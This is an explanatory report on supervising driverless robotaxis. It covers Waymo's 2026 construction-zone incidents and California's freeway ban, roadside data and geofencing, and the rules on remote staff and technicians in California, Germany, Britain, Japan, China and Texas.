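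Emergency crews also respond to false alarms. In early 2023, San Francisco officials complained that Cruise had called 911 three times within a few weeks about unresponsive passengers who turned out to be asleep. A taxi driver can shake a passenger's shoulder, but remote staff can only talk to the passenger and watch through a camera, and an overdose may look much like sleep on a screen.

Calling an ambulance early is defensible, because a sick passenger may die if the company waits too long. But each unnecessary call occupies a crew that someone else may need. A technician could check on the passenger instead, though probably not as quickly as an ambulance crew. Louder alarms in the cabin would cost less and would wake most sleeping passengers.

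### Freeways and construction zones

A stopped car is most dangerous on a freeway. Drivers behind it need more than three times as much distance to stop from 110 km/h as from 50 km/h, and a crash at the higher speed releases nearly five times as much energy. Waymo generally tells passengers in a stuck car to stay seated with their belts on, although they can choose to get out. In a freeway lane, passengers are at risk whether they stay in the car or get out, and so are the technicians and police officers who come to help.

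Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 began when its cars failed to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where crews were working.

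In some of these cases, the software had not recognised the construction zone, and in others it had wrongly prioritised avoiding another hazard. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one such ride on Highway 101, told ABC7 that the car went through the cones and immediately sped up, and police followed it (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026).

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo told NHTSA that it had begun to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The restart was probably limited at first, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return as news on 29 July.

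The correction did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass the California Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers drive back and forth across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

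The California DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways, and the order became public on 17 November. A spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The department cited the two November incidents and noted that they followed earlier restrictions and corrections.

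Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

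Sixteen cars entered construction zones on four dates in seven months, so counting only the dates understates how often this happened. The share of closures that the cars handled correctly would be a fairer measure than incidents per freeway mile, because a car can only make this mistake where there is a closure. Waymo has not published that share.

It is not known whether remote staff contributed to any of these incidents. Waymo's explanation to NHTSA covers only the software, and a car that does not recognise a construction zone would not request help with it. But the recall also gave remote assistants more ability to help once a car is inside such a zone, which suggests that they could do little before. They would still struggle to keep a car out, because at 60 mph it travels about 270 metres in the ten seconds that a quick exchange might take.

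The ban has no end date. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. Neither the DMV nor Waymo appears to have announced a change by early December. Potter reports that Waymo's cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets and that the company still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. KQED describes California's order as covering testing too, so the freeway tests may be taking place in other states.

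### Unpaid oversight and the companies' reply

The officer who swerved in front of the Waymo on Interstate 280 was in effect supervising it, though nobody at Waymo had asked him to. Members of the public do the same when they report a stuck car. San Francisco identified 42 separate incidents during the power cut, and it learned of 32 of them through calls to 311, its non-emergency line. Waymo benefits from this monitoring without hiring, training or paying the people who do it.

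Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, said at the March hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, Futurism reports. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved during the power cut, but city crews had documented at least four such incidents. The city believes many more went unrecorded because crews had more urgent things to do.

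Waymo agreed at the hearing that the city's crews do too much of this work. According to Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders*, the company said afterwards that it had added a manual-control option because emergency crews asked for it, and that it did not intend this to be the usual solution. Waymo also says it had trained more than 25,000 emergency responders by December 2025. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, objected that training crews to move the cars still leaves them with the job. He is right, but some cars will always get stuck, and a trained officer will clear a street faster than an untrained one.

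Quick recovery is a stronger defence on an ordinary day than in an emergency, because a two-minute delay matters far more to someone whose heart has stopped than to a commuter. Most stopped cars drive off by themselves, as they did even during the power cut, but the 96% figure includes every car that moved, however long it took.

Waymo also cites its crash record, including a claimed 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. Fewer crashes mean fewer calls for ambulances and fire crews, which could save them more time than they lose to stuck cars. But crash statistics do not count blocked ambulances, and data on obstruction are scarce. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City & County of San Francisco, 2023) records that when the state asked in 2023 how many unexpected stops driverless cars had made in San Francisco, the city answered that it did not know because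 the companies did not disclose the number.

The city's reports allow a very rough estimate of the incident rate. On 13 December 2025, a more typical Saturday, the city identified six incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight. If the cars drove 100,000 miles in the city that day, which is about what the autumn 2026 estimate for Waymo implies, there was one reported incident per 17,000 miles. The true rate was probably higher because the fleet was smaller in 2025. In the data that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's driverless cars had a police-reportable crash only about once every 780,000 miles.

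One Saturday is a tiny sample, and some of the six incidents may have been trivial, but the estimate suggests that people report problems with robotaxis dozens of times as often as robotaxis have crashes serious enough to involve the police. Human drivers also double-park, break down and freeze in front of fire engines. A fair comparison would require data on how often human drivers do this per mile, which San Francisco does not appear to collect.

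## What roads and traffic authorities can take on

Road authorities often know in advance about the things that stop driverless cars. They approve lane closures, run the traffic lights and hear early about crashes. If that information reached a car in time, the car could take another route or request help sooner, and police officers would have fewer stopped cars to move.

Missing information contributed to a stoppage on 4 July 2026. About a dozen Waymos sat for hours in traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge after San Francisco's fireworks, and tow trucks removed some whose batteries had died, according to Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026). Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reports that Waymo blamed the congestion partly on unplanned road closures.

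### Five tasks for the road side

| Task | Who sends what | What the car does with it | If the data is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of works and closures | The road authority or its contractor sends the place, times and closed lanes | Changes its route or lane early, or slows down | It may drive into an unreported closure or avoid an open road |
| Report signal states | The traffic light controller sends the current colour and the expected next change | Compares this with its camera images and adjusts its speed | It has to rely on its cameras |
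| See round corners | Roadside cameras, radar or lidar send the positions and speeds of road users | Slows for someone it cannot see yet | It may treat an occupied street as empty |
| Direct vehicles away from an incident | An emergency official sends the company a location and a duration | Leaves the area or plans a route around it | It may drive into the scene or avoid streets needlessly |
| Carry the network link | The road operator provides fibre, power and masts | Sends video and receives advice | It loses remote help and must continue or stop by itself |

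A missing report of a closure can send a car towards a road crew, whereas a false one only causes a detour. Designers can allow for this by letting road data make a car more cautious but never less cautious. Waymo's blackout setting is a deliberate exception, because it makes cars send fewer queries to remote staff at dark signals. This is defensible as long as each car still checks the junction with its own sensors.

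### Support levels for roads

In *Road infrastructure support levels for automated driving*, Carreras, Daura and colleagues (2018) proposed a five-level scale, now known as ISAD, for how much help a road gives automated vehicles. They worked for the motorway operators ASFINAG in Austria and Abertis Autopistas in Spain, and developed the scale as part of INFRAMIX, an EU project on mixed traffic. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

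| Level | What the road provides | How often the car needs data |
|---|---|---|
| E | No digital information | Never |
| D | A digital map with fixed road signs | Occasionally |
| C | Electronic signs, incidents, warnings and weather | Every few seconds |
| B | The movements of individual vehicles | Many times a second |
| A | Advice on speed, gaps and lanes | Many times a second |

On a Level D road, the car still has to recognise traffic lights and short-term road works by itself. The ISAD scale is independent of the SAE levels, so an SAE Level 3 car does not need a road of any particular ISAD level. Each ISAD level describes a stretch of road, not a whole network. ASFINAG's database assigns the levels automatically and could in future raise or lower them as conditions change, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Infrastructure support levels for automated driving*. That would be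 useful when a roadside sensor fails, because a car set up to receive Level B data needs to be alerted when the data stops.

In *Road Infrastructure Support Levels for Automated Driving (ISAD)*, Erhart (2021) links infrastructure support levels to temporary gaps in a vehicle's operational design domain, such as those caused by road works or bad weather. In *Cooperative Automated Driving for managing Transition Areas and the Operational Design Domain*, Vreeswijk, Wijbenga and Schindler use "Transition Areas" to mean places where such gaps force a person to take over.

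Earlier warning helps most at these places. Carreras and colleagues put the range of on-board sensors at 200 to 300 metres and estimated that roadside data could extend a car's view to 700 or 800 metres. A Level 3 car normally has to give its driver ten seconds' notice, and at 110 km/h it covers 306 metres in that time. Its own sensors may detect road works too late for the full ten seconds, but a warning at 700 metres would give it 23 seconds. With the same warning, a driverless car at 60 mph would have time for a ten-second exchange with a remote assistant and still be more than 400 metres from the road works.

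At Level A, the road operator takes on part of the remote assistant's job. In AustriaTech's example, the operator instructs a car to use lane 2 because of a construction site 500 metres ahead in lane 1. The car still plans and drives the lane change, so this is assistance. Fraunhofer IVI's *Smart Infrastructure* (2023) describes city infrastructure that supports vehicles to the point of controlling them remotely, which could make its operator a remote driver.

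### Keeping closure data accurate

American road authorities can publish closures in a common format called the Work Zone Data Exchange, which the federal Department of Transportation developed with states and companies. Each record gives the location, direction, start and end times, and the status of each lane. It can also include a reduced speed limit and whether workers are present. A company downloads the feed, matches each record to its own map, and directs its cars away from the closed lanes.

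Data in this format is only as accurate as what people enter, and crews start late, finish early and move their cones. If a crew starts an hour late, cars take an unnecessary detour until it arrives, and if it starts an hour early, people are working in a lane that the feed shows as open. The format therefore lets an authority mark whether someone has verified a closure's times and position. Arrow boards and cones that report their own location can keep the record current without manual entry.

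Accurate lane-level data might have kept Waymo's cars out of the freeway construction zones they entered in 2026, but only if the cars had received it before they had to choose a lane.

### Radio, roadside sensors and control centres

A car can receive road data through the mobile network or from a short-range radio at the roadside. A radio at a junction typically sends one message describing the lanes and which traffic light controls each, and another giving the lights' current colours and the expected time of the next change. These messages reach a few hundred metres and do not pass through the mobile network, so they still arrive when a crowd has overloaded it.

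During the December 2025 power cut, a radio at a junction could have alerted every approaching car that the signals were dark, without involving a remote assistant, if it had a backup battery. Otherwise it would have lost power along with the signals, and a car that receives nothing cannot distinguish a power cut from a broken radio or a junction that never had one.

Roadside sensors are harder to use safely. Suppose a camera on a pole detects a child behind a parked van, and the warning takes 200 milliseconds to reach a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car moves less than three metres in that time, so the warning is still useful. But if the camera misses the child, the car cannot detect the mistake because the van blocks its view. The remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus posed the same problem. The car should therefore slow down when the camera reports someone, but it should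 not speed up just because there is no report.

Traffic control centres combine information from several sources. In 2018, Autopistas had 500 electronic signs and 630 cameras on just over 1,500 kilometres of Spanish road, or roughly one camera every 2.4 kilometres. Staff who notice a stopped vehicle can use the signs to warn human drivers and send the same warning to automated vehicles. Emergency services can also contribute data. HAAS Alert describes in *California's New Era for AV Safety* a product it sells that sends automated fleets live data on emergency vehicles and incidents, but the product depends on agencies connecting their vehicles.

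After the July stoppage, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, proposed that companies in turn share real-time operational data with local agencies, EVwire reports. If the control centre could see which robotaxis had stopped and for how long, it would not have to rely on calls from the public to find out.

### Ordering cars away from an emergency

A geofence is a boundary drawn on a digital map. Since 1 July 2026, California has required driverless companies to obey emergency geofencing messages, which order their vehicles to leave or avoid an area. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can issue them under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024). The process has five steps:

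1. An official notifies the company that they want to send such messages. The company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information.
2. In an emergency, the official sends an address, junction or set of coordinates and states how long the order will last.
3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. Cars inside the area drive out, and the others plan routes around it.
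5. The order expires unless an official extends it.

The two minutes cover only the third step. The statute sets no deadline for cars to clear the area, although Live in the Future's article treats the two minutes as one. The company can still lose its permit or have it limited if its cars break the restriction, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

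Officials may use any commonly available means of communication, so an email might be enough. A small fire department can therefore adopt the system easily, but someone at the company may have to read an address, check the sender and draw the boundary of the area to avoid by hand. A wrong address would leave the real scene unprotected, and a forged message could clear robotaxis from a district that needs them.

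The rule on expiry changed during drafting. California DMV's *Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2025) would have kept an area closed until the agency that issued the message reopened it. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objected that clearing each order would take up dispatchers' and first responders' time. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department then adopted the statute's approach, in which orders expire unless extended. A busy dispatcher can no longer leave a street closed by forgetting to reopen it, but may forget to extend an order while firefighters are still working. Companies could reduce this risk by sending a reminder a few minutes before an order expires.

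Live in the Future reported that nobody had issued a geofencing message under the law by about 22 July. No later use appears to be on the public record, but the statute does not require anyone to publish the messages. Three weeks without a message is also weak evidence of how useful they are, because a company that received an official's notice on 1 July had until mid-August to provide the information.

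San Francisco's earlier, informal messages are a better guide to what to expect. During the December power cut, according to SFMTA, the city sent its first message about the fire on Grant Avenue at 5:32 p.m., 11 minutes before dispatchers asked Waymo to remove the car blocking the street. Under the new law, Waymo would have had to direct its fleet away by 5:34. This would have helped only if the car had not yet arrived, and the city's account does not include its arrival time.

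Geofencing is most valuable when a car cannot recognise an emergency. Live in the Future reports that an empty Zoox drove into an active fire scene on 20 June 2026 because it could not detect heavy smoke, and that Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles. A message from the first crew to arrive might have kept the car away.

It is much less useful in gridlock, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot leave. It is also unclear whether officials could have used it for the July fireworks, since the statute defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected. Closure data sent days ahead would suit a planned event better. California will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

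A federal bill announced in July 2026 would let officials across the country set geofences around emergencies. According to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026), the bill includes no extra money for the public safety agencies that would need training.

### What test roads have shown

ASFINAG equipped a 20-kilometre motorway test site near Graz in Austria, and Autopistas equipped one of the same length on Spain's AP-7. Autopistas planned 100 sensors, or five per kilometre, and at least ten roadside radios, or at least one every two kilometres. ASFINAG already had Level C support, and its radars could provide some of the data needed for Level B. Carreras and colleagues described the equipment in detail but did not report its cost per kilometre or its effect on interventions or crashes.

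China is building on a much larger scale. In July 2024 its government chose 20 cities to pilot "vehicle-road-cloud integration", in which roadside sensors feed a shared computing platform that sends data to vehicles. That year the city of Beijing planned to spend about 9.9 billion yuan on some 6,050 junctions, or about 1.6 million yuan ($230,000) each.

A city could quickly test the effect on interventions by providing the data only every other day. If cars request help once every 10 miles, 20,000 miles without the data would produce about 2,000 requests. A 10% reduction over 20,000 miles with it would probably stand out from chance variation. Waymo's fleet drove more than 20,000 miles in an average hour in February.

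Crashes are too rare for the same test. At the crash rate Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo, reliably detecting a 10% reduction would take roughly a billion miles driven with the data and another billion without it. Authorities will therefore learn little for years from pilots that report only crashes, but counting assistance requests could show them within weeks whether the data makes a difference.

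### Paying for equipment that few vehicles use

A roadside radio costs the same whether ten or ten thousand automated vehicles pass it each day. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions and 500,000 vehicles, and installing a radio costs $50,000 per junction, or $200,000 with sensors, which is somewhat less than Beijing's budget. If the equipment lasts ten years and annual upkeep is 5% of the purchase price, the yearly costs are as follows.

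| | Radio only | Radio and sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Whole city | $7.5 million | $30 million |
| Per automated vehicle at a 0.1% share (500 vehicles) | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Per automated vehicle at a 10% share (50,000 vehicles) | $150 | $600 |
| Per vehicle if every vehicle benefits | $15 | $60 |

These sums can be compared with the cost of remote staff. Staffing one post around the clock at $25 an hour costs about $219,000 a year, or about $5,100 per vehicle at Waymo's February ratio of one person on duty for every 43 vehicles. If roadside equipment halved this cost, which is a generous guess, the radios would pay for themselves once automated vehicles reached a share of about 0.6%, and the radios with sensors at about 2.4%. Accounting for the lower pay of Waymo's staff in the Philippines would raise both shares.

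A city can improve these figures by equipping only the districts where robotaxis cluster. But the city would pay for the equipment while the robotaxi company saved on staff, so the city would have a good case for charging the company a fee.

Authorities can also wait to install equipment. *MANTRA Deliverable D5.2*, by Ulrich, Penttinen and colleagues, provided input for European road authorities' plans up to 2040. If a city installs equipment in 2026 that lasts ten years, it will wear out in 2036, about the earliest that most American vehicles could be automated.

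According to the last row of the table, equipment that also helps human drivers is preferable. Drivers can get closure data through their navigation apps, and clear lane markings and black ice warnings help them whatever share of vehicles is automated. Carreras and colleagues expected electronic signs to remain important for several decades because human drivers would still need them. Closure data is probably the best place to start, since authorities already collect much of it and the main extra cost is keeping it accurate.

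### Dedicated lanes

A lane reserved for automated vehicles would remove many of the encounters with human drivers that make supervision difficult. In *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation*, Martelaro, Fox and colleagues (2022) expected fully automated transit vehicles to appear first in niches such as dedicated rights-of-way, controlled sites and quiet roads.

On a busy motorway, reserving a lane for automated vehicles leaves less space for everyone else. Suppose three lanes carry 4,500 vehicles an hour and each can carry 1,800. If one lane is reserved and 0.1% of vehicles are automated, that lane carries four or five vehicles an hour, while the other two would each have to carry about 2,250. At a 10% share, they would still have to carry 2,025 each. The automated share has to reach 20% before the other two lanes can carry the remaining traffic.

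Letting automated vehicles share a bus lane avoids wasting a whole lane on them, but a robotaxi that stops there blocks every bus behind it. A reserved lane also doesn't separate automated from human-driven vehicles at the junctions at either end.

### Cars designed to need no help from the road

Carreras and colleagues acknowledged that automated vehicles are supposed to work independently of roadside equipment. Companies have good reasons to design them that way. A car that needs roadside data can work only where a public authority has installed the equipment and maintains it. Each connection also gives attackers another way in. And a roadside sensor helps at only one junction, while a better camera or a software update helps the whole fleet everywhere.

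But the independence is incomplete, because on-board systems still depend on reflective lane markings and legible signs, as Carreras and colleagues pointed out, and they do not always recognise a construction zone. A company can make its cars safe without roadside data and still use the data when it is available. An accurate feed of road closures would reduce how often a road crew's safety depends on a car recognising the cones, though it could not provide the proof of reliable detection that California requires before it lifts Waymo's freeway ban.

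## Who the law holds responsible for supervision

Better road data can reduce how often a driverless car needs help, but someone still has to help when it does. Police and courts know whom to hold responsible when a car has a driver. For a driverless car, legislators have to decide which person or company must act in the driver's place, what they must be able to do, and how fast they must respond.

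### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless operation in approved areas since July 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act. The Act creates the role of technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres for a vehicle and switch off its automated driving. The supervisor's approval matters most when the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry:

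1. The vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor approves a manoeuvre if it would not endanger traffic.
4. The vehicle carries it out, unless it finds that doing so would put someone at risk.

The supervisor must also switch the system off when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact any passengers once the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition. The Act does not require anyone to watch each vehicle continuously, but the vehicle must alert the supervisor early enough for a response and stop by itself if it loses the connection.

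The supervisor must act "immediately" in several of these cases. In German law, this means without culpable delay, so a court can ask why a reply was slow, but the Act sets no limit in seconds.

An ordinance issued in 2022 adds qualifications, including a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence. An engineering background should help a supervisor understand a fault message. It would probably not have helped much when the assistant in Michigan misjudged the school bus in Austin, because the assistant needed to recognise flashing lights and a stop arm.

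The vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs it, shares the risk with the supervisor. The keeper must make sure the supervisor does the job and insure them against claims. People injured in a crash can claim compensation from the keeper without proving that anyone was at fault.

Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. A remote driver has the legal duties of a driver, even though no one is in the vehicle. German law therefore distinguishes between approving a manoeuvre and steering the vehicle through it, and a company that wants its staff to do both must satisfy two sets of rules.

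### Great Britain's licensed operator

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places responsibility on companies. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle can travel without a "user-in-charge", meaning a person on board who is in a position to take control, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. One company can hold both roles.

The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Germany's supervisor mainly reacts to signals from the vehicle, whereas a British operator will also be responsible for problems the vehicle did not report. If a car drove into a construction zone without recognising it, as Waymo's cars did in California, it would not request help, but the operator would still have a duty to detect the problem. The licensing regulations will determine how much monitoring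 this takes, and what staff, training and response times an operator needs.

Most of the Act is not yet in force. In 2025 the government set a target of the second half of 2027 for bringing it fully into force, and planned to start a permit scheme for small pilot services in spring 2026. Under that scheme, a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The authority granting the permit must also consult the emergency services and consider how far the service would improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need.

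### Japan, China and the United Nations

Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023, and operators need a permit from the prefectural public safety commission. The operator must keep an appointed supervisor on board or at a remote monitoring station while its vehicles run. If the monitoring equipment stops working properly, the supervisor must end automated driving at once. After a crash, a remote supervisor must notify the emergency services where necessary and send someone to the scene. California will not have a comparable duty to send staff until 2028.

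China regulates robotaxis through national guidelines and city rules. The transport ministry's December 2023 guidelines allow fully automated taxis to use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees. They require at least one officer for every three vehicles, the same ratio that California's legislature considered and dropped.

A United Nations forum on vehicle regulations has been preparing global rules for automated driving systems and was due to vote on them in June 2026. A new UN regulation takes at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so these rules could not have applied by early December. The draft relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It also provides for audits of manufacturers and reports on vehicles in service. It deals mainly with the vehicle and leaves most decisions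 about remote staff to national law.

### California's rules for remote staff

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted new rules that set much stricter conditions for remote drivers than for remote assistants.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Individual permit from the department | None, but the company keeps a record of each person |
| Licence | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for three years | Any valid driving licence |
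| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Certified for each driving task | Certified for each type of request |

The conditions for remote drivers closely match those for safety drivers, which is reasonable because both may have to control a moving vehicle. The California DMV applies the same staff rules to commercial services as to tests.

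The difference gives companies a reason to have their staff's work classified as assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo's tool for prompting a stopped car onto the shoulder, for example, is hard to classify. If the California DMV decided that using it was remote driving, each person who used it would need a permit. According to its statement of reasons, the DMV changed its definitions to follow the SAE standard after the industry objected to an earlier draft.

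Both kinds of remote worker must be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop in its path, and move it as an emergency official directs. If the vehicle has an override system, they must also be able to let the official move it.

A company must describe how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants to have available. The rules do not set that number or require the company to report how often the assistants' answers are wrong.

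Remote staff can work from abroad until July 2028. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the department accepts foreign driving licences, so a Waymo assistant in the Philippines can qualify. Motional has a few assistants who cannot get an American licence because of a disability. They would not qualify without a valid licence from another country, although their job involves no driving.

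The law also sets no fixed limit on how long people may drive robotaxis remotely, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, and taxi drivers for no more than 12 hours in 24 without a six-hour break. Employers of remote robotaxi drivers instead have to assess the risk of fatigue and explain how they will reduce it, which could produce a better schedule than a fixed limit or a much worse one.

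### Thirty seconds to answer

California law also requires companies to continuously monitor the status of every driverless vehicle on a public road, but a person does not have to watch its video. Under the rules for driverless testing, the company describes which data it will monitor, including the state of the network link, and software can do most of the monitoring. These data may show nothing wrong if a car drives into a closed lane without detecting a problem.

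Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated telephone line and through a voice link in the vehicle. The person who answers must understand the vehicle's situation and be able to stop it, move it as directed or let the official move it. Heavy trucks need the telephone line but not the voice link.

Reserving staff for calls from cities and police should not be expensive. San Francisco's calls to Waymo during the December 2025 power cut would have kept one line busy about half the time. With three people reserved for those calls, fewer than 2% would have had to wait, according to the Erlang C formula. Waymo would need more than three because police officers and other cities also call, but far fewer than it needs to assist the whole fleet.

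The law requires an answer within 30 seconds but sets no deadline for clearing the street. A prompt answer helps little if no technician can reach the car.

### Penalties short of a ban

Before April, when a company broke the department's rules, the department could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. It had done this to only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's cars disrupted San Francisco in August 2023, the department had to persuade the company to halve its fleet.

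The department can now order such a reduction. It can also limit the hours, roads or weather in which a company operates, or require a safety driver or support worker on board. A regulator is more likely to use a limited penalty than one that closes a business. In November 2026, for instance, an order took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways but let them keep running on ordinary streets.

The department needs good data to decide when to step in. Its new reports on immobilised vehicles replace disengagement reports and cover commercial services as well as tests. Companies must report how long each vehicle was stopped, what they did to move it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks, and whether several of their vehicles were immobilised at once.

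But the reports cover only vehicles that stopped in a traffic lane and then had to be retrieved or driven by a person, on board or remotely. In the power cut, Waymo's cars drove on by themselves after most of their 1,593 stoppages. Under the new definition, a similar evening might produce only about 60 reports, even if many of the other stoppages had blocked a street for 20 minutes.

### Police notices to companies

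AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, created a way for police to deal with traffic violations when there is no driver to ticket. An officer who sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The process has three steps:

1. The officer records the alleged violation, the licence plate, the time and place, and that the automated system was engaged. The notice goes where the vehicle's registration papers are kept.
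2. The company has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marked it as a priority because the vehicle's driving appeared dangerous.
3. The department can request video and data on the vehicle's speed, steering and braking.

*New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) compared the notices to traffic tickets, but they carry no set fine. The California Assembly Transportation Committee found it unclear what, if anything, the DMV would do after receiving one. Companies have no equivalent of the ticket threshold at which a person loses their licence.

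The committee also pointed out that the police do not have to send the department a copy. If a company fails to forward a notice, the department may never learn of it. Having officers send a copy directly would fix this at little cost.

Even so, the notices could be useful evidence. Twenty notices for the same mistake would suggest a fault in the software or in the instructions to remote staff, and the department could limit the company's permit in response. But an officer must be present to issue a notice, so most violations will not result in one.

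### What SB 1246 will add in July 2028

Besides the duties on communications capacity and remote staffing, SB 1246 contains rules on penalties, remote drivers, technicians and vehicles without manual controls. All of them take effect on 1 July 2028.

Remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California. The rule does not cover remote assistants, although according to the law's introductory findings, people who provide "remote input" should also be in the country. Waymo can therefore keep its assistants in the Philippines. Based on their answers to Senator Markey, none of the seven companies that responded would have to move anyone.

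The rules on local incident technicians should change more. A company must send one immediately when a vehicle blocks traffic or needs help at the scene, or when an emergency official asks for one. The technician must be able to drive the vehicle away or have it towed. For this purpose, emergency officials include public traffic and parking enforcement staff, who often find a stuck vehicle first.

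The legislature weakened the deadline for technicians in stages. The original bill gave them ten minutes to arrive. The next version, according to an analysis of the bill's amendments, required arrival within 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. The final law instead requires the DMV to adopt guidelines on reasonable response times by July 2028. The department must consider traffic, location, fleet size and whether the company could handle several incidents at once.

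Technicians must work for the manufacturer or for a qualifying contractor. A contractor qualifies if it employs at least 50 technicians or uses a towing company that already has an arrangement with a public agency. While the bill was under discussion, the Assembly's Committee on Communications and Conveyance said the threshold of 50 seemed arbitrary, since a small towing firm nearby might arrive sooner. The final wording allows some small firms, but only if they already work with a public agency.

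Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Zoox's robotaxis and Tesla's Cybercab, need another way to clear a street. Remote staff must be able to move the vehicle as an official directs, turn it off and keep it still, or put it in neutral so that people can push it. If the staff cannot get it out of the way, the company must send a technician or a tow truck.

When a shared fault affects a "substantial number" of a company's vehicles in one area, the company must immediately give local authorities the vehicles' location and status. An earlier version covered any event affecting more than one vehicle, but the committee feared this would flood dispatchers with minor reports. The law does not define "substantial". A power cut may be a borderline case because the cause lies outside the fleet, but in December the vehicles stopped partly because they shared the same software.

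Cities and counties will be able to sue. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch a technician or notify the authorities, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. At an assumed fare of $20, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides in February would have brought in $10,000 about every 13 minutes, so the risk to a company's reputation or permit may matter more than the fine.

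The 30-minute threshold also excludes serious cases. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* (Office of Senator Dave Cortese) cites an automated vehicle that became stranded near a grass fire by Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. Even that delay might not have led to the larger penalty. If an officer moves a car after ten minutes, the obstruction ends and the company avoids the larger penalty, even though it did not move the car itself.

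Companies will have to send the DMV their records of response times and obstructions every quarter, and the department will publish summaries for each manufacturer. These figures may do more than the fines to improve recovery, since cities will be able to compare companies for the first time.

### Texas and the federal government

Since 28 May 2026, companies that run driverless vehicles commercially in Texas have needed authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department. An applicant must state, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It must also give the state a plan that tells emergency crews how to reach a support specialist while a vehicle is operating and how to remove the vehicle from the road. The state can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

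Texas sets no response time for remote staff and no rules on their licences or location. If a Cybercab blocked an ambulance in Austin, the crew should be able to find out from the plan whom to call, but Texas law, unlike California's, would not entitle them to an answer within 30 seconds.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes and can order recalls, but it does not license remote staff or set how many a company needs. According to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the US Department of Transportation urged developers to fix vehicles that get in the way of police, fire and ambulance crews, but that request creates no legal duty.

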